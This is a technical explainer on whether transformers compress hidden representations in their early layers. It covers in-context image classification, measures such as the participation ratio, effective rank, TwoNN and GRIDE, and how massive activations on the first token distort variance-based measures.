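# Dimensionality reduction in the early layers of transformers

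## The claim and the terms it needs

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of words, image patches or other items through a stack of layers to make a prediction. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. The network represents each item as a list of several thousand numbers, which every layer revises. Dimensionality reduction means replacing a description like this with one that needs fewer numbers but keeps what matters for some purpose. Statisticians do this deliberately, and several research groups now report that transformers learn to do something like it on their own, in the layers before they classify an input.

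De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) make the claim most directly in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, a study of models that accept both pictures and text. They gave a model a few labelled pictures and one unlabelled picture, then examined what it computed before naming the unlabelled picture's class. They conclude that the model gathers the information that distinguishes the classes into about ten directions in a 3,072-dimensional space. This claim has four parts, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

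1. The model compresses its inputs. This fails if the class information stays spread over as many directions as it arrived in.
2. The compressed result is linearly separable, meaning that a linear function can tell the classes apart. A model could also compress by discarding the class information.
3. Different tasks share the directions. If aircraft took up one set of ten directions and textures another, each task would look compressed and nothing would be common to them.
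4. The compression happens before the model reads out the label. A low dimension at the very end would be unremarkable: with three possible labels, de Senneville and colleagues point out, the answer at the final layer lies in a space of three dimensions, one for each label.

"Early layers" is a loose phrase here. In Ministral 3 (3B), the model used for most of the results, class information in the text tokens is clearest after layer 16 of 26, so "early" means before the layers that retrieve the label.

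### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. In a vision-language model a separate network, the vision encoder, turns each picture into a series of vectors, and these join the same sequence as vision tokens. Each layer then adds two things to every token's vector: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token alone. For one token,

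$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}.$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state after layer $\ell$. It is the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores are its prediction of the next token.

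The individual coordinates have no special role in this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Anyone looking for compression therefore has to examine directions (weighted combinations of coordinates) and subspaces (all combinations of a few chosen directions). A single attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different parts of the network can pass information through different subspaces of the same stream without disturbing one another. What a layer writes stays there until another layer removes it. A hidden state can thus hold a small class signal alongside a lot of unrelated content.

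The choice of which token's hidden state to measure also matters. In the models discussed here, a text token receives information only from tokens before it, so only the last token can draw on the whole input. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured the last token for that reason. De Senneville and colleagues had no such token for a picture in the middle of a prompt, so they averaged the hidden states of all its vision tokens. They call this average a proxy because classification works better from a token at the centre of the object than from one on the background.

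### What an attention head does

An attention head moves information from one token to another, and a layer runs many heads side by side (32 in Ministral 3). Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into two operations that one can study separately. The query-key product determines which tokens the head reads from. The output-value product determines what it copies from them. In the notation of de Senneville and colleagues, a head adds to the hidden state $r_n$ of token $n$ the vector

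$$\Delta r_n = W_{OV}\, R\; \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{R^\top W_{KQ}\, r_n}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where the columns of $R$ are the hidden states of the tokens up to and including $n$, $W_{KQ}$ and $W_{OV}$ are matrices that the model learned in training, and $d_h$ is the number of dimensions the head works in.

For each token $i$, the head computes a score $r_i^\top W_{KQ}\, r_n$. This is a dot product between the hidden states $r_i$ and $r_n$ after learned matrices have acted on them, so it measures their similarity only along the directions those matrices select. The softmax function turns the scaled scores into positive weights that sum to one; for instance, scaled scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then multiplies each hidden state by $W_{OV}$, takes the weighted average and adds it to $r_n$.

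The score is linear in either hidden state when the other stays fixed, which is why researchers focus so much on linear structure. A head that matches a new picture to earlier ones can only use differences between classes that affect this score.

### Classifying from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is the performance of a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. In a K-way N-shot task the prompt holds K classes and N labelled examples of each. These NK items are the support examples, and after them comes one unlabelled item, the query. A 2-way 2-shot prompt made of sentences might look like this, with the role of each line on the right:

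```
text: My parcel never turned up.    label: Rud    support example
text: We danced until two.          label: Baz    support example
text: The lift has broken again.    label: Rud    support example
text: My sister passed her exam.    label: Baz    support example
text: The train left without us.    label:        query

^ forerunner token
```

The right continuation is "Rud", which here goes with bad news. The labels are deliberately nonsense. Gao and Gao (2026) point out in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* that with arbitrary labels a model has to learn a mapping it cannot have memorised. The usual labels are "Foo" and "Bar", which probably occur together in training data. After seeing one of them as the first label, Ministral 3 (8B) gave the other a probability of 48.9% at the second example. With "Rud" and "Baz" the figure was 0.0%, so de Senneville and colleagues used those two,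 adding "Gip" when they needed a third. Their standard task is 3-way 3-shot, with three support pictures for each of three classes, plus a query. All three classes come from one of ten datasets, so the model may have to distinguish three types of aircraft. Guessing gives an accuracy of 33%.

The forerunner token is the token just before a label, here the colon after "label". Every example has one. The model predicts the query's label from the hidden state of the query's forerunner token, so this is the natural place to look for information about the query at a given layer. In a support example, the forerunner token comes before the example's own label, and information flows only forwards, so its hidden state cannot contain that label. If the hidden states of the support examples' forerunner tokens still fall into groups by class, the grouping must come from the inputs or from earlier examples.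 The label tokens are unsuitable for this test because their hidden states can contain the labels.

### Linear separability and the nearest centroid classifier

Two classes of hidden states are linearly separable if there is a direction $w$ and a number $b$ such that $w^\top h + b$ is positive for every state $h$ in one class and negative for every state in the other. This means that a flat surface divides the classes. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are not linearly separable from (0, 1) and (1, 0), because no straight line has one pair on each side. With more than two classes, each class has its own linear score, and a state is assigned to the class with the highest score.

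Linear separability is easy to obtain with few points and many dimensions. Nine hidden states in a 3,072-dimensional space are almost always linearly independent, in which case some linear function separates them under any labelling, even a random one. Separability is therefore meaningful only if the function also works on examples not used to choose it.

De Senneville and colleagues test this with the nearest centroid classifier (NCC). It averages the support vectors of each class and gives the query the class whose average has the largest dot product with it:

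$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,c_i = k} x_i, \qquad \text{prediction} = \arg\max_k \; x_M^\top \mu_k .$$

Here $c_i$ is the class of support example $i$, $x_i$ is its vector and $x_M$ is the query vector. Suppose class A has support vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), class B has (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.8), and the query is (0.9, 0.3). The centroids are (0.9, 0.1) for A and (0.1, 0.9) for B. The score for A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.84, and the score for B is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the classifier assigns the query to A. Averaging the query's dot products with the support vectors in each class (0.90 and 0.78 for A) gives the same scores, and this averaging is close to what a matching attention head computes.

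NCC has nothing to train, so high accuracy on queries is good evidence that the classes are separable, but low accuracy is much weaker evidence that they are not. If we add a third coordinate unrelated to class to every vector in the example (5 and −1 for the supports of A, −3 and 1 for those of B, and −2 for the query), the third coordinates of the centroids are 2 and −1. The scores become −3.16 for A and 2.36 for B, so the classifier gets the query wrong. The first two coordinates still separate the classes as well as before, but the classifier can show this only after we find the right subspace and project the vectors onto it.

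Something similar seems to happen in real models. De Senneville and colleagues found that NCC on the raw hidden states of forerunner tokens did little better than guessing, although the model itself classified 82.4% of the queries correctly. They first had to learn a projection onto a subspace they named the Shared Discriminative Geometry. With text, Cho, Kato and colleagues, in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024), needed no learned projection. Using Llama 3 70B and six datasets of sentences, they fitted a centroid classifier to the forerunner tokens of 256 inputs and reached high accuracy on others. Sample size may explain part of the difference, because irrelevant coordinates largely cancel in an average over many examples but hardly at all in an average over three. Their results support separability and its timing, with the encoding of each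 sentence forming in roughly the first 28 of 80 layers and the copying of labels coming later. The results give less support to shared directions, since Cho and colleagues describe the later comparison as taking place in task-specific subspaces.

### Three meanings of compression

Papers in this area use "compression" for at least three quantities.

One quantity is the number of dimensions that the whole cloud of hidden states occupies, whatever the variation represents. Cheng and colleagues measure it as intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. The second is the spread within a group relative to the distance between groups. In *From Compression to Expansion*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) use such a ratio, the task-distance normalized variance, and find that it falls and then rises with depth. Their groups are tasks (such as "next letter" and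 "to uppercase"), not the classes within a task. The third is the number of directions needed to separate the classes, which is what de Senneville and colleagues mean. They estimate it with the participation ratio, a count of the directions that carry most of the weight in their learned projection.

The four support vectors from the worked example show that these quantities can change independently. In the table, relative spread is the average variance of the two classes divided by the squared distance between their centroids.

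| Change to the support vectors | Dimensions of the whole cloud | Relative spread | Directions needed to separate A from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.016 | 1 |
| Add the irrelevant third coordinate | 2 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Move each vector halfway to its centroid | 1 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Project all vectors onto the diagonal (1, 1) | 0 | undefined | separation impossible |

The last row shows that the falling dimension a paper reports can come with a loss of class information. The projection sends all four vectors to the same point, (0.5, 0.5), which compresses the cloud as far as possible but makes the classes impossible to tell apart.

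Trained models show similar mismatches. In the five language models that Cheng and colleagues examined, linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity reach their full accuracy around the layers where the cloud's intrinsic dimension peaks. Valeriani and colleagues, in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), report that the dimension first grows and then shrinks, and they recommend the layers at the low point for downstream tasks. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) gives evidence against choosing the low point. It uses entropy, which is low when token vectors occupy few directions, and finds that clean separation by meaning appears only in later layers, after entropy has begun to rise. The ratio used by Jiang and colleagues can also fail to track whether the model can produce the answer. In their letter tasks the query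 never changes, so a tight cluster shows that the model has identified the task. At the layer where the clusters are tightest, applying the model's own output step early still mostly fails to produce the right letter.

NCC chooses between two classes using the difference between their centroids. For K classes, these differences span at most K − 1 dimensions, so a 3-way task never needs more than two directions. Consistent with this, Gao and Gao, who worked with two classes of sentences, found that attention heads write the class into the label tokens along a single direction for each task. Ten dimensions would be many for one task with three classes, but it is few for de Senneville and colleagues' setup, which fitted one projection per layer to tasks drawn from about 2,000 classes. The figure doesn't limit how many other directions the hidden states vary along.

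## Choosing a measure of dimension

Dimension is a property of a set of vectors, so researchers have to choose the vectors before the formula. Some take one hidden state, usually the last token's, from each of thousands of prompts. Others take the hidden states of all the tokens in a single prompt. Both choices give a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one per vector, and one column for each coordinate of a hidden state. Some of the measures below use only the variance of these vectors along straight directions, and others use only the distances between neighbouring vectors.

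### Measures based on variance

The measures in this group turn the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix into one number. Once we subtract the average row from every row of $X$, the covariance matrix is $\frac{1}{n}X^\top X$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances of the cloud along its principal components. The first component is the direction in which the cloud varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

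The simplest is the number of components needed to reach a set share $s$ of the total variance:

$$m_s = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{i \le m} \lambda_i \ge s \sum_i \lambda_i\Big\}.$$

For eigenvalues of 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5, reaching 90% of the variance takes three components, 95% takes four and 99% takes all five. This count is useful for storing or reconstructing the vectors to a known accuracy. However, the threshold is arbitrary, and a high share of variance can hide a large loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports an extreme case. It used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each vector from a few learned directions, to reconstruct hidden states of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. The reconstructions captured 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the first principal component. Both figures are possible because that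 component held nearly all of the total.

The participation ratio needs no threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $m$. The five eigenvalues above give 100²/3,550, or about 2.8. Squaring the shares gives large eigenvalues most of the weight, so the ratio hardly responds to small ones. If ten directions each have a variance of 1 and an eleventh has a variance of 0.01, the participation ratio is 10.02. Removing the eleventh direction only lowers the ratio to 10, even if that direction is the only one that distinguishes the classes.

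Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, uses the entropy of a matrix's singular values after dividing them by their sum. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so for that matrix the shares are the same $p_i$ as before:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Like the participation ratio, this measure equals $m$ when there are $m$ equal eigenvalues. It gives small eigenvalues more weight than the participation ratio does and is never lower. For the five eigenvalues, it is about 3.4.

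Published effective ranks are not always comparable, because authors apply the definition to different matrices. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, applies it to a covariance matrix, as above. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to the activation matrix, whose singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues if the data are centred in the same way. Taking square roots makes the values more even, which raises the effective rank of the example from 3.4 to 4.5. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, use squared singular values, don't subtract the mean, and report the entropy without taking its exponential. Their plots show normalized entropy while their text gives values in bits, so readers can't safely convert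 a reported 0.5 into a number of directions.

A formula can also resemble the participation ratio but measure something else. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) sum the squared shares $\left(h_i^2 / \sum_j h_j^2\right)^2$ over the coordinates of a single hidden state. The reciprocal of this sum counts the coordinates that account for most of that vector's length. It depends on the coordinate axes and does not measure how many directions a cloud of vectors occupies.

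### Measures based on neighbour distances

A curved cloud of points can extend in many linear directions even when a few coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed, and estimators calculate it from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the points lie on a $d$-dimensional surface with roughly constant density, the number within a small radius $r$ of a given point is proportional to $r^d$.

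TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only the distance $r_1$ from each point to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest. Suppose we know $r_2$. Exactly one other point lies closer, and under constant density it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The probability that it lies within a smaller radius $r$ is the ratio of the two volumes, $(r/r_2)^d$. Writing $\mu = r_2/r_1$, it follows that

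$$P(\mu > m) = P\left(r_1 < \frac{r_2}{m}\right) = m^{-d} \qquad (m \ge 1).$$

The result does not depend on the density, so the density can vary across the cloud as long as it is nearly constant out to each point's second neighbour. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points in one dimension, but for one point in 1,024 in ten dimensions.

The last equation also means that $\log \mu$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The estimate of the dimension is therefore

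$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mu_i}.$$

A mean log ratio of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10, and a mean of 0.5 gives 2. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, instead estimate $d$ by plotting the logarithm of the fraction of points with a ratio above $\mu$ against $\log \mu$, which should give a straight line with slope $-d$. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, use a maximum-likelihood formula that averages $\log(r_k/r_j)$ over all neighbours $j$ closer than the $k$-th. With $k = 2$, this is the same as the formula above.

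Two neighbours describe the cloud only at its smallest scale, where noise may dominate. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional at the scale of a hand and three-dimensional at the scale of its fibres. GRIDE (generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator) extends the method to more distant neighbours, usually the $k$-th and the $2k$-th. Given the distance $r_{2k}$, the $2k - 1$ closer points fall uniformly in the ball of that radius. The fraction of its volume that lies within $r_k$ then follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $k$. With $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$, that fraction is $v = \mu^{-d}$, so the density of $\mu$ is

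$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{\mu}\cdot\frac{v^{k}\,(1-v)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. GRIDE chooses the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable. With $k = 1$ the method is TwoNN. The mean of the same distribution yields a rougher estimate that one can work out by hand:

$$\hat d_k = \frac{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{2k-1}}{\text{mean of } \log(r_{2k}/r_k)}.$$

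The next step is to repeat the estimate with $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and look for a range of $k$ where the estimate stays the same. The table uses invented ratios for a three-dimensional cloud with some noise.

| Neighbours compared | Numerator | Mean log ratio | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1.000 | 0.100 | 10.0 |
| 2nd and 4th | 0.833 | 0.208 | 4.0 |
| 4th and 8th | 0.760 | 0.253 | 3.0 |
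| 8th and 16th | 0.725 | 0.242 | 3.0 |
| 16th and 32nd | 0.709 | 0.236 | 3.0 |
| 32nd and 64th | 0.701 | 0.350 | 2.0 |

TwoNN alone would give an estimate of ten. The plateau at three is a better estimate, because noise inflates the values at the smallest scale, and at the largest scale the neighbourhoods reach the edges of the cloud. If the estimates never level off as the scale changes, the cloud has no single intrinsic dimension, and it is more honest to publish the whole series than one value from it.

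### Why the two kinds of measure disagree

Consider the curve

$$x(t) = (\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 5t, \sin 5t)$$

with $t$ spread evenly from 0 to $2\pi$. One number fixes every point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. TwoNN will find this given enough points, because a short piece of the curve is nearly straight. Each of the ten coordinates has a variance of ½ and none correlates with another, so the covariance matrix has ten equal eigenvalues. Both the participation ratio and the effective rank are 10. If the curve continued up to cos 50t and sin 50t, they would be 100 and the intrinsic dimension would still be 1.

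The participation ratio can also be far lower than the TwoNN estimate, so neither kind of measure bounds the other. A long, thin cloud with a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.0001 along each of 50 others has a participation ratio of 1.01. If the cloud has 5,000 points, hundreds of them lie close to any given point along the long direction, so the 50 thin directions largely determine which is nearest, and TwoNN returns a value far above 1.

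This difference matters for claims about linear separability. If the range of $t$ is divided into ten equal arcs, assigned alternately to two classes, the sign of the last coordinate of the ten-dimensional curve, $\sin 5t$, separates the classes perfectly. A circle, $(\cos t, \sin t)$, has the same intrinsic dimension, but no straight line can separate the classes on it, because a line cuts a circle into at most two arcs. Attention heads compare hidden states through dot products, so a head could use the first representation directly but not the second. When intrinsic dimension falls, classes may become easier to separate linearly, harder, or neither.

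### What one huge direction does

Variance-based measures have another weakness, which has turned out to matter a great deal for language models. Suppose a cloud has 99 eigenvalues of 1, so that its participation ratio is 99. Now add one more direction with an eigenvalue of 1,000. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{(1{,}000 + 99)^2}{1{,}000^2 + 99} = \frac{1{,}207{,}801}{1{,}000{,}099} \approx 1.2 .$$

The original 99 directions are unchanged, and no information about them has gone. The other measures respond very differently to the same addition:

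| Measure | 99 eigenvalues of 1 | The same, plus one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Components for 90% of variance | 90 | 1 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 95 | 46 |
| Participation ratio | 99 | 1.2 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 99 | 2.0 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 99 | 57 |

A single extreme vector can produce an eigenvalue like this, but it has much less effect on neighbour-based measures. A point very far from all the others is almost equally far from its first and second neighbours, so it contributes a log ratio near zero, which hardly changes the mean over thousands of points.

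### Massive activations and the compression valley

In language models the extreme vector usually belongs to the first token. A few of its coordinates have enormous values, which researchers call massive activations. Shi and colleagues traced how they arise in Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, the hidden states of all tokens have similar lengths. In layer 7, the MLP and the normalization step just before it make the first token's state hundreds of times longer, and later layers leave this state almost unchanged. Although the first token is an ordinary piece of the input, because Qwen3-4B has no special start marker, its enlarged vector points in nearly the same direction for every input. The largest source of variance among the tokens is therefore almost useless for distinguishing one input from another.

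Attention sinks appear with it. A sink is a token that receives much of a head's attention although it carries little information about the content. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink when the first token receives, on average, at least 0.3 of the head's attention weight. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when there is nothing useful to copy. The head can then put weight on the sink, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

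Earlier work had found that the entropy of a prompt's token vectors falls steeply in the middle layers and later recovers, a pattern with the name "compression valley". Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a massive activation is enough to produce it. The square of the largest singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the greatest value that $\|Xv\|^2$ can take for a vector $v$ of length one. Choosing $v$ along the first token's vector $x_0$ gives a lower bound:

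$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; \left\| X \frac{x_0}{\|x_0\|} \right\|^2 = \|x_0\|^2 + \sum_{i \ne 0} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens in which the first vector has length 1,000 and all the others have length 1. The first direction then holds at least 1,000,000/1,000,999 of the total, or 99.9%. Their bound on the entropy limits the effective rank to about 1.015, however the other 999 vectors are arranged. Those 999 could all point the same way or in 999 different directions, and the measure would scarcely register it.

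The measurements fit the proof. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B. Entropy fell and sinks formed at the layers where the length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Across models, the layer-to-layer changes in this length and in entropy had a correlation of −0.9. The pattern also appeared in single-prompt runs of larger models, with up to 120 billion parameters. Gemma 7B instead starts with long vectors for all tokens and shrinks every one except the first, but the resulting ratio of lengths has the same effect.

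They then deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. That token's vector stayed at most twice as long as the others, the sink rate fell from 0.85–1.0 to zero, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several layers, and the valley vanished only after the same deletion in all of those layers. In some models the sinks survived even though the entropy no longer fell, so the two phenomena are separable.

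Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still interpret the valley as real compression. They propose that models mix information between tokens, compress it, and then refine it, noting that linear classifiers trained on hidden states do best at 25–75% of the depth, where entropy is low. This inference is weak because their own theorem shows that entropy would be low whatever happened to the informative tokens. Low entropy may therefore coincide with the best layers for classification without causing the better performance. Training the same classifiers on models whose massive activations have been removed would settle the question.

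The same difficulty affects the broadest recent evidence of mid-layer compression, reported by Eliasof. Across 14 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the effective rank of a prompt's tokens was lowest at an intermediate layer in 99.97% of 19,880 cases. Eliasof interprets this as the model compressing the whole prompt before comparing the possible answers. Rewording the prompt, reordering the answers and replacing a candidate answer did not change which layer had the lowest effective rank. A massive activation would also produce this stability, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations emerge at a fixed layer in each model regardless of the input.

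Eliasof's alternative normalizations don't settle the matter. With no centring, the share of cases with an intermediate minimum fell to 85.714%, or twelve fourteenths, which is what would result if twelve models had the minimum on every prompt and two never did. Subtracting the mean token vector and then scaling each vector to the same length gave 91.3%. Outliers have to be removed before the mean is computed, because scaling afterwards doesn't undo their effect on it. If the first vector in a prompt of 100 tokens has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, the mean has a length of about 10. Subtracting it gives each of the other vectors the same component of length 10, pointing away from the first token. After scaling, about 99% of each of these vectors' squared length lies along that direction.

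### What remains without the first token

Delisle and Tan tested this by dropping tokens from the measurement without changing the models. They ran about 10,000 tokens of encyclopedia text through each model, in passages of up to 128 tokens, and computed the first principal component's share of the variance at a middle layer.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
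|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59% | 2.85% | 2.85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.52% | 66.73% | 14.87% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% | 88.16% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65% | 91.60% | 91.60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% | 99.68% |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the apparent collapse onto one direction came almost entirely from the first token. In Gemma-2-2B, other special tokens also contributed. In the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction still dominated after excluding both the first token and other special tokens, so dropping the first position does not always remove the dominant direction. Running the model without its start marker does not always remove it either. Llama-3.1-8B without the marker had a first component of 98.24%, and removing the first remaining token only reduced this to 91.25%.

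Filtering by length worked better in the one model where Delisle and Tan report its effect on this share layer by layer. In Qwen3-8B they removed every token whose vector was more than five times as long as the median, which was 0.8% of the tokens, or about one per 128-token passage. At layer 7 the first component's share fell from 99.71% to 2.91%. The participation ratio must lie between $1/p_1$ and $1/p_1^2$, where $p_1$ is the largest share, so the filter raised it from below 1.01 to at least about 34. After filtering, the share was 2.54% at layer 18 and 7.91% at layer 30. Three layers of one model are limited evidence, and the largest share is only a rough guide to dimension. Still, variance was most concentrated at layer 30, the last of the three, whereas a mid-layer valley in dimension would have made it most concentrated at layer 18.

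Prompt length affects the result too, because outliers make up a smaller share of a longer prompt. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the first component accounted for 87.6% of the variance in passages of 128 tokens, 66.6% at 512 and 33.0% at 2,049. Two groups that measured the same model on prompts of different lengths could therefore report quite different amounts of compression.

This does not directly affect studies that take one late token from each prompt, as Cheng and colleagues did, because their point cloud excludes the first token. The same is true of the forerunner tokens of de Senneville and colleagues. But massive activations can occur on delimiters such as punctuation, and a forerunner token is often a colon, so the length of its vector is worth checking. Averages over vision tokens need more care. In DINOv2, a vision transformer that Delisle and Tan also examined, the first component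 held 96.2% of the variance among image patches. The longest patch vector was 57 times the median length, so it counts as much in an average as 57 ordinary ones. In versions of the model with extra "register" tokens, which take over the role of these patches, the first component's share was about 4%. Before relying on an average of the vision tokens in Ministral 3, it is worth measuring whether they contain similar outliers.

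### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many directions must one keep to reconstruct the states to a set accuracy? | Number of principal components | Depends on the threshold |
| Over how many directions is most of the variance spread? | Participation ratio, with the first component's share beside it | One outlier can bring it close to 1 |
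| Do many weak directions add up to something? | Effective rank | Conventions differ between papers |
| How many numbers describe the cloud locally, allowing for curvature? | GRIDE over a range of neighbours | Needs many independent points |
| The same, when a quick estimate is enough | TwoNN | Reads noise as dimension |
| How many directions separate the classes? | None of these on raw hidden states; a subspace fitted to the classes comes first | Needs labels and held-out tasks |

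Four checks apply whichever measure one chooses.

1. Sample size. After centring, $n$ vectors span at most $n - 1$ directions. For a Gaussian cloud that varies equally in $D$ directions, the measured participation ratio is about $nD/(n + D)$, so 1,000 states give roughly 754 in a space where the true value is 3,072. Repeating the measurement on half the data shows whether the number has settled. For TwoNN the random error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the estimate, or 1.4% with the 5,000 prompts that Janapati and Ji used. Error from uneven density shrinks far more slowly, because halving the distance between neighbours in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many points.

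2. Neighbourhood scale. Plot the GRIDE estimate against the number of neighbours and give the range in which it is flat. Remove duplicates first. If every prompt ends in the same colon, the last-token vectors are identical before the first attention layer, $r_1$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. The points should also be independent. Zhang and colleagues took hidden states from successive steps of generated answers, so a point's nearest neighbours may come from the same answer. Janapati and Ji worried that prompts with examples in common would look artificially alike, and they repeated part of their study with no shared examples. The trend was the same.

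3. Normalization. State whether the mean was subtracted, whether each vector was scaled to equal length, in which order, and whether the shares come from eigenvalues or singular values. A comparison between two papers is safe only if all four answers agree.

4. Outlier tokens. Compare the longest vector with the median at every layer, remove the outliers, and only then recompute the mean and the dimension. Try more than one cutoff. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan reduced the first component's share from 75% to 8% with a cutoff of five or ten times the median length. A cutoff of twenty times removed no tokens at all and left the share at 75%.

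## Measuring all the variation, layer by layer

A layer profile is a graph of dimension against depth. A profile of intrinsic dimension reflects all the variation between inputs, whether or not it helps tell classes apart. Most published profiles rise in the early layers and fall later, which counts against the claim that early layers compress.

### The procedure

1. Choose several thousand inputs that are independent of each other.
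2. Choose one vector to represent each input: the last token's hidden state, or the average over all tokens.
3. Record that vector at every layer, always from the same place within the layer.
4. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer's cloud, with TwoNN or with GRIDE over a range of neighbours.
5. Repeat with the words of the inputs in random order.
6. Repeat with an untrained copy of the model, or with checkpoints from early in its training.

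The input text mainly affects the height of the curve. Cheng and colleagues found lower dimensions for text from novels than for encyclopedia articles or a mixture of web text and other documents, but the rise began at nearly the same layer in all three. In two of their models, lengthening the sequences from 20 to 128 tokens hardly changed the results. The position of a peak is therefore easier to compare between studies than its height.

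The choice between last token and average affects how to interpret a rise in dimension. Before the first layer, the last token's vector represents a single word, so some of the later increase comes from information arriving from the rest of the text. An average over tokens includes every word from the beginning, but loses their order. Averaging also lowers the estimated dimension. Valeriani and colleagues checked this for *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* and found a lower curve of the same shape, but they used a convolutional image network, so the result is only indirect evidence about transformers.

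Where in the layer we measure matters because an MLP's output is only one of many additions to the hidden state, so a hump in the MLP outputs doesn't establish a hump in the hidden states. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, measured both and found a clear hump in the MLP outputs but smoother changes in the hidden states.

Valeriani and colleagues kept only a quarter of their points to limit the effect of noise on the estimate, since the remaining neighbours are then further apart. Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE and picked a scale by eye from the flat part of each curve, usually around the 32nd neighbour. Halving or doubling the scale barely changed the profiles.

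The last two steps are controls. Putting the words in random order keeps the vocabulary and word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. An untrained model has the same architecture but has learned nothing. If a peak still appears under either control, it can't be evidence of learned language processing.

### Protein and image models

Valeriani and colleagues produced the first detailed profiles of large transformers in 2023, mostly for models that don't handle language. They ran about 25,000 proteins through three sizes of ESM-2, which learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They also ran 90,000 photographs through three sizes of image GPT, which learns to predict the next pixel of a picture. They then averaged the vectors over all the tokens of each input.

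In ESM-2 the dimension rose quickly in the first third of the layers, to about 20 in the smallest model, 25 in the medium one and 32 in the largest. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the network. This low value was nearly the same in all three models, although their hidden states have 480, 1,280 and 2,560 coordinates. An earlier study that compared protein sequences directly, without a neural network, had estimated their dimension at 6 to 12, so the plateau may reflect the real variety of the proteins. In the last layers the dimension rose back towards its value at the input, as one would expect of a model that has to predict specific missing amino acids at the end.

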